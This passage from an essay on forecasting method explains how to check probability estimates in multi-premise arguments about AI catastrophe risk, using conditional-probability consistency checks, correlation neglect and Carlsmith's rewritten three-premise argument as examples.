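The arithmetic can't show which number to change, but the 45% is suspiciously close to the forecaster's 40% for P(H), as if they had supposed that institutions failed and then raised their estimate a little, like the people in the experiment. Their other three numbers imply that 32 of the 50 worlds in which institutions fail are hard. If that sounds right when they think about those worlds, the 45% was the mistake. If they instead picture most institutional failures as ordinary carelessness with systems that were easy to align, the 80% may be too high.

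An experiment on AI forecasts suggests that going back to the reasons behind the estimates works better than taking their average, about 27%. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with forecasts by GPT-5.1 that contradicted one another. Moving the numbers to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but improved accuracy by only 2.8%, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. They then trained a second model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and revise them together. This left some contradictions but improved accuracy by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%.

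The forecaster should estimate the four numbers on different days, or at least without looking at the earlier estimates. Otherwise they can work out the fourth from the first three and will pass the check however bad the numbers are. If the check fails, it then makes sense to consider all four together.

A forecaster can pass this check without conditioning. Someone who puts P(F|H) at 50% because P(F) is 50%, and P(H|F) at 40% because P(H) is 40%, gets 0.20 in both orders because they multiplied the marginals each time. To catch this, they need the side-by-side comparison, where they would have to explain why difficulty makes no difference to the chance of failure.

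### Marking repeated causes

A forecaster can also list the causes behind each premise and mark those that appear twice. A repeated cause isn't always a mistake, as in the opacity model, so the forecaster can then check whether the calculation already includes its effect.

The same list should record where the evidence came from, so that the forecaster doesn't count two articles about one experiment as two pieces of evidence.

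The economists Enke and Zimmermann studied this kind of mistake in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants estimated an unknown number from several computer-generated reports. In one condition, the reports had some information in common. Many participants treated the reports as independent and gave the shared information too much weight. They mostly had the mathematical skills to avoid this, and did much better when the experimenters drew their attention to the overlap. This suggests that simply looking for overlaps may help, though people assessing real arguments have to work out for themselves which sources overlap.

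### Carlsmith's rewritten argument

Carlsmith published a different kind of check by rewriting his six-premise argument with three premises. He gives them probabilities of 65%, 35% and about 20%. The third combines the last three premises of the original.

The shorter version's total of 4.6% is close to the original 5.1%, but it should be at least as high, because any catastrophe that satisfies all six of the original premises also satisfies the three in the shorter version. Raising the probability of the shorter version's last premise from 20% to 23% would fix this. The discrepancy is too small to matter to anyone deciding how worried to be, but it shows that two estimates can be close and still violate the rules of probability.

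He also worded the argument positively, in terms of what would have to go right. With the numbers from the shorter version, there is a 35% chance that the relevant systems don't become feasible by 2070. If they do, there is a 65% chance that alignment isn't much harder than building something tempting to deploy. If it is, there is still an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Adding up the three ways of escaping gives

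35% + (65% × 65%) + (65% × 35% × 80%) = 95.4%

which leaves a risk of about 4.6%.

Changing the wording is a good test for people who avoid high probabilities. Their caution lowers their overall risk estimate when they are asked how likely each thing is to go wrong, and raises it when they are asked how likely each thing is to go right, so a large difference between the two answers would reveal the habit. Carlsmith's numbers in the shorter version don't go above 80% in either wording, so the test is unlikely to detect the habit there.

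If one author's versions agree, that can rule out some problems, such as an arithmetic slip or a total that depends heavily on the number of premises. It can't show that the author's outlook is right, because the same outlook produced every version. It also can't show much about conditioning if the author knew what answer to expect, and Carlsmith was trying to make his versions agree. A stronger test would give each version to different people, chosen at random, who hadn't seen the others. If the six-premise group gave much lower answers than the three-premise group, that would be evidence that people lose track of what they have supposed as the list gets longer.
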